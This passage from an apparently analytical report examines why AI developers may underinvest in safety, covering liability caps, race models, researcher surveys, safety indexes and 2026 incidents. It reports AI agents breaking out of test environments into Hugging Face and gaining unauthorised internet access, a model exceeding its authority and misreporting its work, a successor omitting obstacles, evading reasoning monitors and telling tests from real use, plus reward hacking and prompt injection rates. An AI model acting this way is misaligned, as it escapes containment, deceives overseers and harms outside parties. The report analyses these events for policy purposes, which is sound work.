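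Since the model has only one developer, it shows that a company can test too little even without competition. It is also a partial answer to the argument that developers will be careful because they too would suffer in a catastrophe, since each developer counts only their own loss. An executive who accepts a 0.1 percent chance of dying in return for an enormous reward may be making a reasonable choice for himself, but if the same chance applies to 8 billion people, the expected number of deaths is 8 million.

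Guerreiro and colleagues assume that a small test does almost no harm and reveals everything. This assumption is plausible for a program that might spread misinformation, but less plausible for an agent that might escape. The break-ins that became public in the summer of 2026 happened during tests.

### Research that rivals can copy

A company that pays for safety research does not always keep the benefit. Suppose a method for detecting deceptive behaviour costs $100 million to develop and would be worth $40 million to each of five companies. Together they would gain $200 million, but no single company would pay for it if the other four could copy it free. Askell and colleagues note that a company that enters a market late can generally benefit from the leader's research, which is one reason to let someone else go first.

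Five companies can also agree to pay $20 million each for joint research, as Askell and colleagues recommend. Such an agreement is much easier to reach than one among millions of people who live near polluted rivers. Each company would still prefer to stay out and copy the result, so the agreement would need some way to exclude those that don't pay.

A company may even want rivals to copy its safety method if a rival's accident would hurt everyone. Grace (2023) lists how much one party's safety work benefits everyone among the reasons AI development need not be a simple arms race. The company is more likely to hesitate to publish a method that also makes models more useful, because doing so would help competitors win customers.

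Some safety spending gives competitors little to copy, such as months of testing on a company's own model or a delay in releasing it. Free copying is therefore a reason to expect companies to spend too little on basic research in particular, and governments can fund that research without deciding which products are safe.

### How much can a company lose?

Dean Ball, who has advised the White House on AI policy, illustrated the judgment-proof problem, or liability cap, with a hypothetical cyberattack that uses one of Anthropic's models and does $5 trillion of damage. Anthropic was worth about $800 billion, so a court could bankrupt it but not recover most of the money. Ball concluded that companies have "little incentive" to avoid catastrophes if prevention has real costs now. In *AI Safety Is Underfunded by Design*, Baker (2026) quotes the passage and replies that the incentive is large,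 but smaller than it should be.

Ball's text gives no probabilities or cost of prevention, so the ones that follow are invented. Suppose a safety measure cuts the yearly chance of the $5 trillion attack from 1 percent to 0.5 percent. Its yearly value to society is

0.005 × $5 trillion = $25 billion.

The company can lose at most $800 billion, so the measure is worth

0.005 × $800 billion = $4 billion

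to its owners. If the measure costs $10 billion a year, society would gain $15 billion from it, but the company would lose $6 billion and therefore declines.

The result depends on how much the company is worth. Bloomberg Government's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) put Anthropic's value at $965 billion in June, and Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported in September that a stock market listing could value it at $2 trillion. Baker instead adjusts the value downward, assuming that a company worth $800 billion would be bankrupt after losing $400 billion, because much of its value is goodwill, which disappears once the company is in serious trouble.

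| Most the company can lose | Yearly value of the measure to the company | Would it pay $10 billion? |
|---|---|---|
| $400 billion | $2 billion | No |
| $800 billion | $4 billion | No |
| $965 billion | $4.8 billion | No |
| $2 trillion | $10 billion | Breaks even |
| $5 trillion | $25 billion | Yes |

The example also treats safety as a single purchase, although companies can usually choose how much to buy. Baker therefore presents a version in which each extra dollar reduces risk by less than the one before. The attack has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening, and his results imply that every $20 million spent cuts the remaining risk by 90%. A company that can lose $400 billion would spend $13.3 million, while the best amount for society would be $35.2 million.

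The company has only 8 percent as much at stake as society, but it spends 38 percent of what society would prefer, because the first precautions are the most effective. About $109 million of expected harm would remain after the company's spending, compared with $8.7 million after society's preferred spending. (Baker's figure of $122 million appears to include the company's $13.3 million in spending.) If safety works like this, a capped company stops too early, but it takes so many precautions that people could easily think it had taken enough.

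The cap matters less when a measure has other benefits. If the $10 billion measure also prevented ordinary failures that cost the company $7 billion a year, the company would adopt it. Shareholders who own stock in many companies would also lose money on their other holdings after a $5 trillion attack, so they have reason to want more caution than the company's own value would justify. But the calculation assumes that victims could prove the company responsible. If they succeeded only half the time, the threat of damages would be even weaker.

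### Can liability close the gap?

In theory, liability works perfectly when a company can pay for all the harm it does. In Guerreiro and colleagues' model, a developer that had to compensate everyone in full would make the same choices about research, testing and release as a planner who cared about the whole society, so no official would need to approve the product.

The result changes when damages cannot exceed the developer's revenue, an even tighter cap than the company's value. After a test, the developer still makes the right decision. If damages would take all its revenue, it has nothing to gain from selling and would suffer its own share of the harm, so it withdraws the program. Before a test, however, the developer expects to keep the profit if the program turns out to be harmless and to lose only its revenue if the harm is enormous. It therefore tests too rarely and builds programs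 that are too risky.

Compulsory testing removes that gamble. Guerreiro and colleagues find that combining it with liability gives almost the best possible result, even when liability is capped, provided the test is short compared with the time the product will be in use. Compulsory testing without liability doesn't achieve this, because the developer would still sell products that harm others. A government licence alone doesn't either, because the developer would still choose riskier research than society would.

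Another approach is to charge the company before anything goes wrong. In the cyberattack example, $4.2 trillion of the harm lies beyond the $800 billion that the company can lose. A yearly fee equal to the expected value of that excess would be $42 billion at a 1 percent risk and $21 billion at 0.5 percent. The safety measure would then save the company the full $25 billion, $21 billion in fees and $4 billion in its own expected losses, so the company would willingly pay $10 billion for it. The fee might also drive the company out of business, which would be the right outcome if its products were worth less to society than the remaining risk.

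Trout (2024) proposes a scheme of this kind. Developers alone would be liable for disasters, even if they had been careful, and would pay a fee for each training run above a certain size. The fee would reflect risk, but Trout recommends basing it on effective compute, roughly the computing power used, adjusted for efficiency improvements, because that is easier to measure than danger. But if the fee depended only on computing power, a company would pay the same with or without the $10 billion safety measure. The fee would encourage it to train smaller models, but not to make a model of a given size safer.

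AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose money if a specified disaster happens. A developer would pay investors a basic rate plus a surcharge based on an independent rating of its safety practices. This would reward precautions directly if the rating measured real danger and not just paperwork. *Liability for Misuse of Models* describes Ball's own proposal, which concerns misuse by customers. Government-licensed private organisations would set safety standards and compete with each other, and a developer's liability would be tied to those standards.

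All these remedies require someone to estimate the danger. Nobody can currently show that a measure cuts the risk of catastrophe from 1 percent to 0.5 percent rather than from 0.1 percent to 0.05 percent. In the second case, the measure would be worth only $2.5 billion a year to society, so it would not be worth buying for $10 billion. The prospect of paying compensation after the event also cannot deter a company from risking extinction, because nobody would be left to sue.

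### The race for the lead

Competition can make companies less careful. Askell and colleagues describe this as a collective action problem, in which every company would be better off if all were careful, but each expects to gain by cutting corners. If all do, they end up in roughly the same positions relative to their competitors, but with more dangerous systems.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's project succeeds with a probability equal to its safety and otherwise causes a disaster.

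A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose everyone knows the capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the second team by D. Let s be the leader's safety. The second team can accept defeat, in which case the leader succeeds with probability s. The second team's expected payoff is then

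s(1 − e).

To overtake the leader, the second team must reduce its own safety to just below s − D. It then wins, and its expected payoff is about

s − D.

The second team gains by overtaking if s − D is greater than s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > D/e. The leader can therefore keep its safety at D/e, or at 1 if D/e is larger than 1, without giving the second team a reason to cut corners. Armstrong and colleagues state the same result.

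With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.3, so the chance of disaster is 70 percent. With enmity of 0.5, safety rises to 0.6 and the chance of disaster falls to 40 percent. If the leader in the second case raised its safety to 0.8, the second team would get 0.4 by accepting defeat and almost 0.5 by overtaking, so it would overtake.

When capabilities are public, adding teams makes the race more dangerous because the top two are likely to be closer in capability. What teams know about capabilities also affects the danger. The following figures come from applying Armstrong and colleagues' formulas to teams whose capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

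| Teams | Enmity | Chance of disaster if nobody knows any team's capability | Chance of disaster if everyone knows all capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |

Teams that don't know where they stand in the race are more careful, because they might cut corners without needing to. Extra teams generally make the race more dangerous, but they can make it safer if each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. The winner is then likely to be a strong team that doesn't need to take risks.

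The table does not show that AI companies should keep their progress secret. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two companies repeatedly choose how fast to advance. In that model, hidden capabilities make it harder to keep to a slower pace. Secrecy removes a reason to panic about a close rival, but it also prevents companies from checking that the rival is slowing down.

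The percentages are not forecasts for the AI industry, because Armstrong and colleagues assume that there is one race with one winner, that all teams feel the same enmity toward each other, and that each unit of safety reduces speed by one unit. The model has no customers, so making a system safer does not increase sales. If some safety work made a system more useful, a team could become safer without falling behind.

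Being first may also be less valuable than assumed. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that late entrants often do better, because they can learn from the leader's mistakes and know more about the market and the rules. AI companies may keep competing for the lead indefinitely. In that case, a company with a small lead would still have reason to hurry, but one mistake would not decide the outcome. But if progress came in a sudden leap, the winner might be so far ahead that customers and courts would have no time to react.

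### Does a shared disaster deter companies?

The danger to developers themselves deters them less if they expect someone else to build the same system. Suppose winning is worth 20 to a company if all goes well, a catastrophe costs every company 100, and its chance is 30 percent whoever wins. The company that wins can expect

0.7 × 20 − 0.3 × 100 = −16.

A company that loses to a rival has an expected payoff of −0.3 × 100 = −30. Both companies would prefer that nobody built the system, which would give them 0. But if a rival will build it anyway, −16 is better than −30, so each company races to build a system that it expects to leave it worse off than if nobody had built it.

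In this example, making the catastrophe worse doesn't change the difference between winning and losing. If the harm is 200, the winner can expect −46 and the loser −60, so the difference is still 14. The central argument of *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is that a harm everyone suffers equally cancels out when a company compares racing with losing.

The cost of a catastrophe cancels out only if the company's own choice has no effect on the risk. Suppose that if the company left the race, its rival would slow down and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 30 to 20 percent. With a cost of 100, racing gives −16 and staying out gives −20, so the company still prefers to race. With a cost of 200, racing gives −46 and staying out gives −40, so it prefers to stay out. Fear of a disaster can therefore make a company careful, but only if the company thinks its own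 caution will reduce the overall risk.

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model companies that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. They find that splitting the same total resources among more companies shifts them towards speed. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) then arrives sooner, and the risk of catastrophe once it arrives is higher.

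A company can expect to gain from achieving AGI only if the number of companies racing is below a critical level. Above that level, companies keep racing even though they can expect to lose from achieving it. Dziuda told the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that a catastrophe would affect a company whether or not it took part, so it may as well "hope to be the one that wins".

Giving each company more resources, such as computing power, always makes AGI arrive sooner, but the effect on safety also depends on that critical number. When there are few companies, extra resources can lower the risk of catastrophe on arrival, because developers put more into safety as well as speed. Above the critical number, extra resources raise that risk. A limit on computing power could therefore make AI more dangerous in a market with few companies and safer in one with many. To choose the right policy,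 a government would need to know whether the industry was above the critical number, and that depends on things nobody can measure well, such as how much companies value winning.

Merging companies would reduce the pressure to race in this model, but it could also weaken customers' pressure for safety, because people who dislike one developer's safety record need another developer to switch to. Askell and colleagues note that a company with no competitors would probably have weaker market incentives for safety, though still some. A merger could therefore slow a race to AGI but make ordinary products less safe.

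In the Chicago model, if one company convincingly commits to a slower and safer approach, the others should slow down too, and all can end up better off. A public project that put safety before speed could have a similar effect. Askell and colleagues add that companies are more likely to cooperate if they trust each other, lose little by being careful when others aren't, and gain little by cheating. A promise that competitors can't check meets few of these conditions.

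The model also gives companies a selfish reason to ask for rules that bind everyone, as OpenAI did in September 2026.

People who think racing is a mistake can accept much of this. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which is about states more than companies, argues that supporters of racing overestimate the reward for winning and ignore how racing provokes opponents to race too. Supporters and critics agree that a shared danger alone may not stop a race. They disagree about whether one competitor's restraint would make the other slow down or let it win, and a mathematical model cannot settle that without evidence of how real competitors react.

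### Which kinds of safety do markets supply?

Market incentives are strongest when a customer suffers the harm, notices it, knows which product caused it and can switch to a better one. Few AI failures fully meet all four conditions, but some come close.

| Harm | Who suffers most | What customers can do about it |
|---|---|---|
| An agent deletes a customer's files | The customer | Notice, complain and switch |
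| A chatbot gives a false medical answer | The customer | Switch, if they discover the mistake |
| A company leaks private conversations | Its customers | Switch, often long after the leak |
| A criminal uses a chatbot for fraud | Strangers | Switch on principle |
| An agent breaks out of an internal test | Another company | React only if someone reports it |
| An AI system causes a global catastrophe | Everyone | Nothing after the event |

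The boycott of ChatGPT over a military contract shows that some customers act on principle, but the app data showed no similar response to the summer's break-ins. Markets can also reward the appearance of safety. A developer may lose more sales when its chatbot insults a celebrity than when its test environment has a weakness that nobody outside the company knows about, so even a company that spends heavily on safety may spend on the wrong kind.

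The conclusion about catastrophes depends mainly on the assumption that preventing them costs extra. If the methods that make a shop's AI agent reliable also kept a far more powerful agent under control, customers would already be paying for most of the necessary work. The liability cap would then matter little, and the most careful team in a race might also be the fastest. But if controlling powerful systems requires long delays, research with no commercial use, or a decision not to build a profitable model, customers have little reason to pay for it. Engineers would have to work out which precautions belong in which group. Armstrong and colleagues and Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues both assume a trade-off between safety and speed.

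## What have developers done about safety under commercial pressure?

Leading developers have weakened their promises to pause, but two of them paused some training in 2026 after their own security failures. Most of these steps also protected the companies' property or products, so they are weak evidence of how much a company would give up to protect the public. Outsiders can't tell how much developers devote to safety, because the companies publish almost no comparable figures for staff, money or computing power.

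### What do AI researchers worry about most?

Few AI researchers name existential risk as their greatest worry. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a University College London survey from June and July 2024. The team emailed 99,516 researchers who had published AI papers and analysed replies from 4,260 of them, about 4 percent. Of the 3,718 who answered "What one thing most worries you about AI?", 3.4 percent wrote about existential risk. Malicious use came first at 10.6 percent, followed by other misuse at 9.9 percent, misinformation at 8.8 percent and jobs at 7.1 percent.

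O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers mostly see AI as a normal technology, and that public debate gives extinction too much prominence. But a question that allows one answer shows only which worry comes first. A researcher who considers misinformation certain and extinction 5 percent likely may well write "misinformation". If all her colleagues held the same views and answered the same way, nobody would name extinction, while a survey that asked for probabilities would show 5 percent.

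That is the median answer from an earlier AI Impacts survey of 2,778 AI researchers, which asked directly about extinction and similar disasters. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports that about 40 percent of respondents gave catastrophic outcomes more than a 10 percent chance. Critics think a question like this pushes people the other way. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* argues that the survey may have been biased towards alarm, and O'Donovan and colleagues object that it treated researchers as if they could forecast such disasters.

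The number of possible answers also affects the percentages. O'Donovan and colleagues sorted the replies into 51 categories, so an even spread would have put about 2 percent in each, and existential risk got about 1.7 times that. In the study by Saeri and colleagues, 21.6 percent put dangerous AI capabilities among their top three concerns, which is also about 1.7 times an even share. Much of the sixfold difference between the two percentages comes from the format.

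Related worries also fell into separate categories. Alignment and control received 4.0 percent, advanced AI 2.0 percent and human disempowerment 1.0 percent. With existential risk, they total 10.4 percent, about as much as malicious use. The true combined share could be lower, because one reply could count in up to three categories and some worries about alignment concern everyday decisions rather than disasters.

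Eighty-seven percent of the researchers thought AI's benefits outweighed or matched its risks, and 9 percent thought the risks were greater. However, 77 percent of those surveyed worked at universities or research organisations, so the survey is weak evidence of what staff at leading developers think. It also took place two years before the break-ins of summer 2026.

### Do experts know the arguments about loss of control?

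Field surveyed 111 people with machine learning experience, a tenth of those he contacted. Two thirds were academics, 16 percent worked in industry and 9 percent were AI safety researchers. Seventy-seven percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 percent that such risks are generally overstated. At least one in five must have agreed with both statements, which is consistent if they think the risks are real but exaggerated.

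Many did not know the standard vocabulary. Sixty-three percent had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. It is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate aims, such as avoiding being switched off. (Field's summary says that only 21 percent had heard of the term, which doesn't fit his own results, since the other 37 percent knew at least a little about it.)

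The least concerned respondents were also the least familiar with such terms. Field takes this as a reason to explain the concepts better. But people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it, and he recruited most of the safety researchers through a fellowship on the subject. A sceptical engineer may also have considered the same idea under another name. Only about 18 respondents worked in industry, too few to show what developers' employees think.

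Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reported that the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 because he no longer thought it possible to develop AI safely. His colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent. Another colleague, Samuel Marks, said developers continue partly for commercial reasons and partly because they believe less responsible rivals would otherwise get ahead. Three people from one company cannot represent an industry, but Marks's account matches the race models, in which companies build a system they would prefer nobody built.

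### How much do developers spend on safety?

For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), the Future of Life Institute asked nine developers in April how many technical employees worked mainly on safety research. Five returned the survey, and only the Chinese company Z.ai gave a number ("10+"). Z.ai's team works on the safety of current products, for example by blocking jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its rules). OpenAI listed eight teams and projects but no staff numbers. The institute did not ask about budgets or computing power.

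The large sums that companies announce often pay for things other than the safety of their own models. The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit connected with the company, has committed $25 billion to curing disease and to "AI resilience", and promised to invest at least $1 billion of that by March 2027. OpenAI did not tell the institute how much would go to each. Some of the money will support independent testing and safety research by outside researchers, which is different from spending more on the safety of OpenAI's own models.

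Anthropic has pledged $200 million to work with governments on studying AI's economic effects, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. The pledge equals about two days of the roughly $3.1 billion a month that Anthropic expects to pay SpaceXAI for computing power once all the capacity is available. Research on economic effects such as job losses is useful, but it does not make a model easier to control.

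The largest gap in the figures may be how much computing power goes to safety research. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's total commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. Safety research would get $8 billion of that at a 1 percent share and $80 billion at 10 percent, and the total doesn't show which is closer to the actual amount.

Even if developers published full accounts, people could disagree about what counts as safety work. An engineer who trains an agent to stay within its instructions is improving both its safety and its usefulness, so a company with 1,000 such engineers could count all of them as safety staff or none. After the summer's incidents, Anthropic moved about 150 engineers to security, reliability and privacy. That is a real shift of resources, but some of those engineers may be preventing outages or protecting customers'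 data, and the total doesn't show how many work on containing agents.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that work on responsible AI is growing but not keeping pace with the deployment of AI. A developer could therefore increase its safety budget every year and still fall behind. The report's finding may describe the trend better than any company's claims about its safety spending.

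### How do outsiders grade developers?

The Future of Life Institute grades companies on 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts read the evidence and give each company a letter grade in the areas they know. The institute converts the letters into numbers, from 0 for an F to 4.3 for an A+, and averages the experts' grades in each area. A company's overall score is the average of its six area scores.

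| Company | Overall score | Existential safety | Information sharing | Returned the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | D+ | B+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | D+ | B− | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | D | B− | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 | F | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | F | D | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | F | D | No |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D | No |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D− | No |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | D− | No |

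Because all six areas count equally, openness can make up for poor preparation. Anthropic's B+ for sharing information (3.3) and its D+ for existential safety (1.3) average to a C+ (2.3). The five companies that returned the survey also have the five highest scores. This may be because careful companies are more open, or because openness itself earns better grades. The institute acknowledges that it often can't tell poor transparency from poor practice, and that it has to assume companies' official reports are true.

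Two of the indicators reward cooperation or agreement with the institute: whether a company answered its survey, and whether it endorsed an October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. A company can oppose a ban and still run careful tests. Reviewers set their own weights for the indicators, so the effect on the grades is unclear. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long campaigned on catastrophic risk and that several reviewers share its concerns.

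Mistral, a French company, told Axios that the index penalises models whose weights anyone can download. Weights are the numbers that determine what a model can do. Mistral argues that its customers can add the controls they need and that outsiders can examine an open model. This is reasonable for a bank with its own security staff, but a criminal who downloads the model can remove controls just as easily. Openness also doesn't explain why Mistral hasn't published a safety framework (a plan for managing the risks of its most capable models).

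The index uses evidence from before 3 June 2026, so its grades do not reflect the summer's break-ins, but it did identify a relevant weakness. OpenAI told the institute that outside safety testing had finished only after many of its own teams were using the model. It also said it had no written policy requiring it to notify anyone outside the company if a model exceeded its risk limit for release. A month later, an internal research model broke into Hugging Face.

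Other scorecards are based on tests of the models rather than on the companies' documents. In December, Gray Swan, an AI safety start-up, launched a tracker with 17 benchmarks. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports the tracker's results for reward hacking, in which a model scores well by exploiting a loophole without doing the task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did this in 0.8 percent of tests, two of Anthropic's models in 4.1 percent, xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9 percent and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 percent.

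Google did much better on prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in a web page or document the AI reads. Attackers compromised Gemini 4 Argon 2.3 percent of the time within 15 attempts, compared with 94.3 percent for an open model from Nvidia. A company's models can therefore be among the best on one danger and among the worst on another, and a smaller model may behave differently from the flagship. Gray Swan says it funds its own public tests and controls the findings, although it developed 12 new benchmarks with Nvidia.

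Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced another index on 1 December to help users and decision-makers choose a model. The index measures how reliably models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones, including when someone tries to trick them. But a model that always refuses to explain how to make a weapon could still leave its test environment during an ordinary task.

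### What happened to the promises to pause?

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all committed to pausing development if their systems approached certain danger thresholds. By June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute, all four had weakened or dropped those commitments. Anthropic had promised to pause regardless of what others did, but under the new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, released in February, it would only consider pausing, depending on its competitors. OpenAI's updated framework also lets the company adjust its requirements in response to competitors.

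The companies can reply, as supporters of racing do, that a pause achieves little if a careless rival takes the lead, but each company decides for itself whether its rivals are careful enough. The institute's reviewers thought that Anthropic's retreat had undermined safety frameworks across the industry.

Anthropic and OpenAI have since said they support having the option of a joint slowdown, and the head of Google DeepMind has said he would support a pause. They would want several well-funded developers, including some in China, to stop at the same time on terms that everyone could verify. The institute points out that the proposals do not define what would start a pause, what would end it or who would decide. A company that sincerely wanted a joint pause would have good reason to settle these points early, because any party can easily claim that vague conditions have not been met.

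Companies have kept other commitments unevenly. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, leading developers promised to write safety frameworks. Five of the nine companies in the index have published one, while Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai have not. When the institute asked how far companies had put their frameworks into practice, Google DeepMind answered "fully", Anthropic and Meta "substantially", and OpenAI said that the work was in progress. Outsiders cannot verify these answers, so OpenAI may be further behind or may have judged itself more strictly.

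### The pauses after the summer's break-ins

Companies still paused work voluntarily after weakening their safety promises. OpenAI paused some training after its models broke into Hugging Face. In September it halted training and evaluation of its most capable models because a research model had exploited a misconfiguration to get limited internet access. It resumed training on 1 October, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*.

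When it resumed, OpenAI made a more lasting change by barring internet access during the training of its most advanced models. This protects companies like Hugging Face, which had nothing to gain from OpenAI's tests. It also protects OpenAI from lawsuits. The company had informed more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents. Even with the new defences, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, said in late October that they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems.

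Anthropic delayed training a new base model for more than a month while it strengthened its defences against theft of its model weights. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026) reports that the company disclosed this in October, when it filed for a stock market listing. Anthropic also warned investors in the filing that pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind its competitors.

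By thezvi's account, Anthropic's revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 45 percent in three months, or about 13 percent a month. If such a delay pushed all that growth back by a month, a quarter's revenue would be roughly $2 billion lower. The actual cost was probably smaller, since Anthropic kept selling its existing models and new models are only one reason for its growth. Still, a delay can easily cost more than the safety pledges that companies advertise, and outsiders learned of this one only from a legal document.

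Model weights are valuable property, so companies have their own reasons to protect them, but OpenAI and Anthropic still fall short. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026), which relays a Financial Times report from December, security assessments placed both companies at or below level 3 on the RAND Corporation's five-level scale. Security at that level may keep out criminals, but probably not skilled hackers working for a foreign government. Anthropic had acknowledged this weakness in August and said no leading developer had reached the necessary level.

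Better security would require isolating systems from outside networks and limiting what employees can access, which would slow development. Most of the harm from a stolen model would fall on other people, so a developer has too little reason to accept that delay. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, said the companies could do much more and "should frankly be required to".

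### Why did OpenAI hold back a model?

Stanciuc (2026) reports that OpenAI cancelled the October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed tests of safety and alignment, including honesty. OpenAI said the model was not good enough at staying within its authority or at telling users what work it had done.

Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra delayed OpenAI in a close contest with Anthropic for business customers. But those customers dislike an agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work, so the delay also protected sales. The decision would have been clearer evidence of OpenAI's concern for people other than its customers if the model had been pleasant to use and dangerous only to those other people.

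OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, days before Anthropic's expected stock market debut, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). The new model was not clearly safer than the one already on sale. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), quoted at length in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that it did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. But it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work, a fault close to one of those that had led OpenAI to scrap GPT-6.1.

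OpenAI also found that the new model was better at evading monitoring of its written reasoning in some tests, and showed more signs of distinguishing tests from real use. If a model behaves well mainly when tested, a good score is weaker evidence of how it behaves in real use, so thezvi thinks similar scores on such tests indicate a regression.

These comparisons are with GPT-6 Astra, so they don't show whether GPT-6.2 improved on the cancelled version. OpenAI says it applied its strongest safeguards so far, and the low rate of reward hacking that Gray Swan found is independent evidence in the new model's favour. To check whether OpenAI kept to its standard, an outsider would need the results of GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2 on the same tests and the minimum scores OpenAI required for release.

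### Did the industry want to slow down?

AI companies' leaders and employees disagreed about whether to pace development. In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support ways of pacing it. In September, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down, and mentioned that Meta had delayed one of its models over safety and security concerns. His position is consistent if each company can recognise its own dangerous models, but it works less well if companies release models too early because they fear their competitors.

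Anthropic agreed to let outside evaluators work inside the company whether or not other developers did the same. But by thezvi's reading of its stock market filing, it would slow development only as part of an industry-wide effort. Hosting evaluators is the less demanding precaution, since it takes some staff time and may embarrass the company, while slowing down could lose it the lead. In the filing, Anthropic also describes using AI to build better AI as central to its business, and it expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this.

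On 29 September, six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. No court can enforce it, so companies give up little by signing. Signing may even help them avoid stricter laws, although OpenAI had asked Congress for mandatory rules earlier that month. The accord will have made a difference if an auditor delays a release that a company wanted, or if a company that violates the accord loses a contract.

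Companies' statements about safety also don't always match their actions on legislation. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found this mismatch at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI, and thought these companies' reassuring public statements were a poor guide to their practice. A company that signs a voluntary promise while lobbying against a law with the same content probably values its freedom to break the promise. Opposition to a law with different content is weaker evidence of this, because the company may think that law is badly written.

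### What drove these decisions?

A company might make the same safety announcement because of pressure from customers, fear of the law, a wish to protect its property or moral conviction. The motive affects what else the company would do.

| Motive | What one would expect | Closest case in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | The company fixes faults that users notice and publicises the step | OpenAI holds back GPT-6.1 Astra |
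| Fear of the law | It acts where victims could sue, and discloses what the law requires | OpenAI bars internet access during training |
| Protecting its property | It guards against theft before other dangers | Anthropic delays a base model |
| Conviction | It accepts a loss that no customer, court or rival forces on it | Anthropic gives up a Pentagon contract |

None of these matches is certain. Refusing the Pentagon's terms clearly hurt Anthropic, but the company gained subscribers afterwards. It may not have expected them, and if so, the refusal is good evidence of conviction. Its delay of a base model fits theft prevention best because Anthropic gave that reason and doesn't seem to have used the delay to win customers. But an employee who feared that a hostile government would steal a dangerous model would have wanted the same delay.

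OpenAI's September pause is harder to classify. The model involved was for internal research, so few customers would have noticed. The break-ins had exposed the company to lawsuits and regulation, but they had also shown its staff that their containment did not work. Internal messages could help explain the decision, especially ones from before the incidents became public. Publicity or legal risk probably prompted the pause if safety staff had asked for an internet ban in the spring and managers had refused because of the delay it would cause, but probably not if managers had already approved the ban.

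Comparisons could also help show why companies take precautions. If one state made developers liable for harm done by their internal models, another did not, and a company tightened its tests only in the first, fear of liability would be the best explanation. A company driven by conviction would take the same precautions in both states and keep them after press coverage faded.

Anthropic's stock market listing may provide another test, since outside shareholders could object to expensive precautions. As thezvi reads it, the founders can keep control of the company through a special class of shares. That would let them make costly safety decisions, or reckless ones, over shareholders' objections.

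### What could insurance reveal?

Insurers lose money if they underestimate risk, so they have a reason to price it carefully. An insurer might, for example, charge a developer $50 million a year for $1 billion of cover, but only $30 million if an independent firm monitored the developer's agents. Monitoring would then save the developer $20 million a year in premiums, even if no customer cared about it. The discount would also show how much the insurer thought monitoring was worth.

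Insurers can also write exclusions, which remove certain losses from a policy. An exclusion for AI makes the developer pay for those losses itself. This gives it more reason to be careful, but only about losses up to the amount that would bankrupt it. Exclusions are therefore not always bad for safety, though they may leave victims uncompensated if the developer can't pay.

Anthropic told investors that it could face lawsuits over harm caused by its models, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Pravda.Ru's *Anthropic S-1 Warns of AI Existential Risks and Shutdown Resistance* reports that Anthropic also warned that insurers may lack the capacity or expertise to cover catastrophic losses, because they have no history of such claims. The warning about insurers is Anthropic's view rather than an insurer's. Companies going public also have good reason to list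 every risk they can think of, so that investors cannot later complain.

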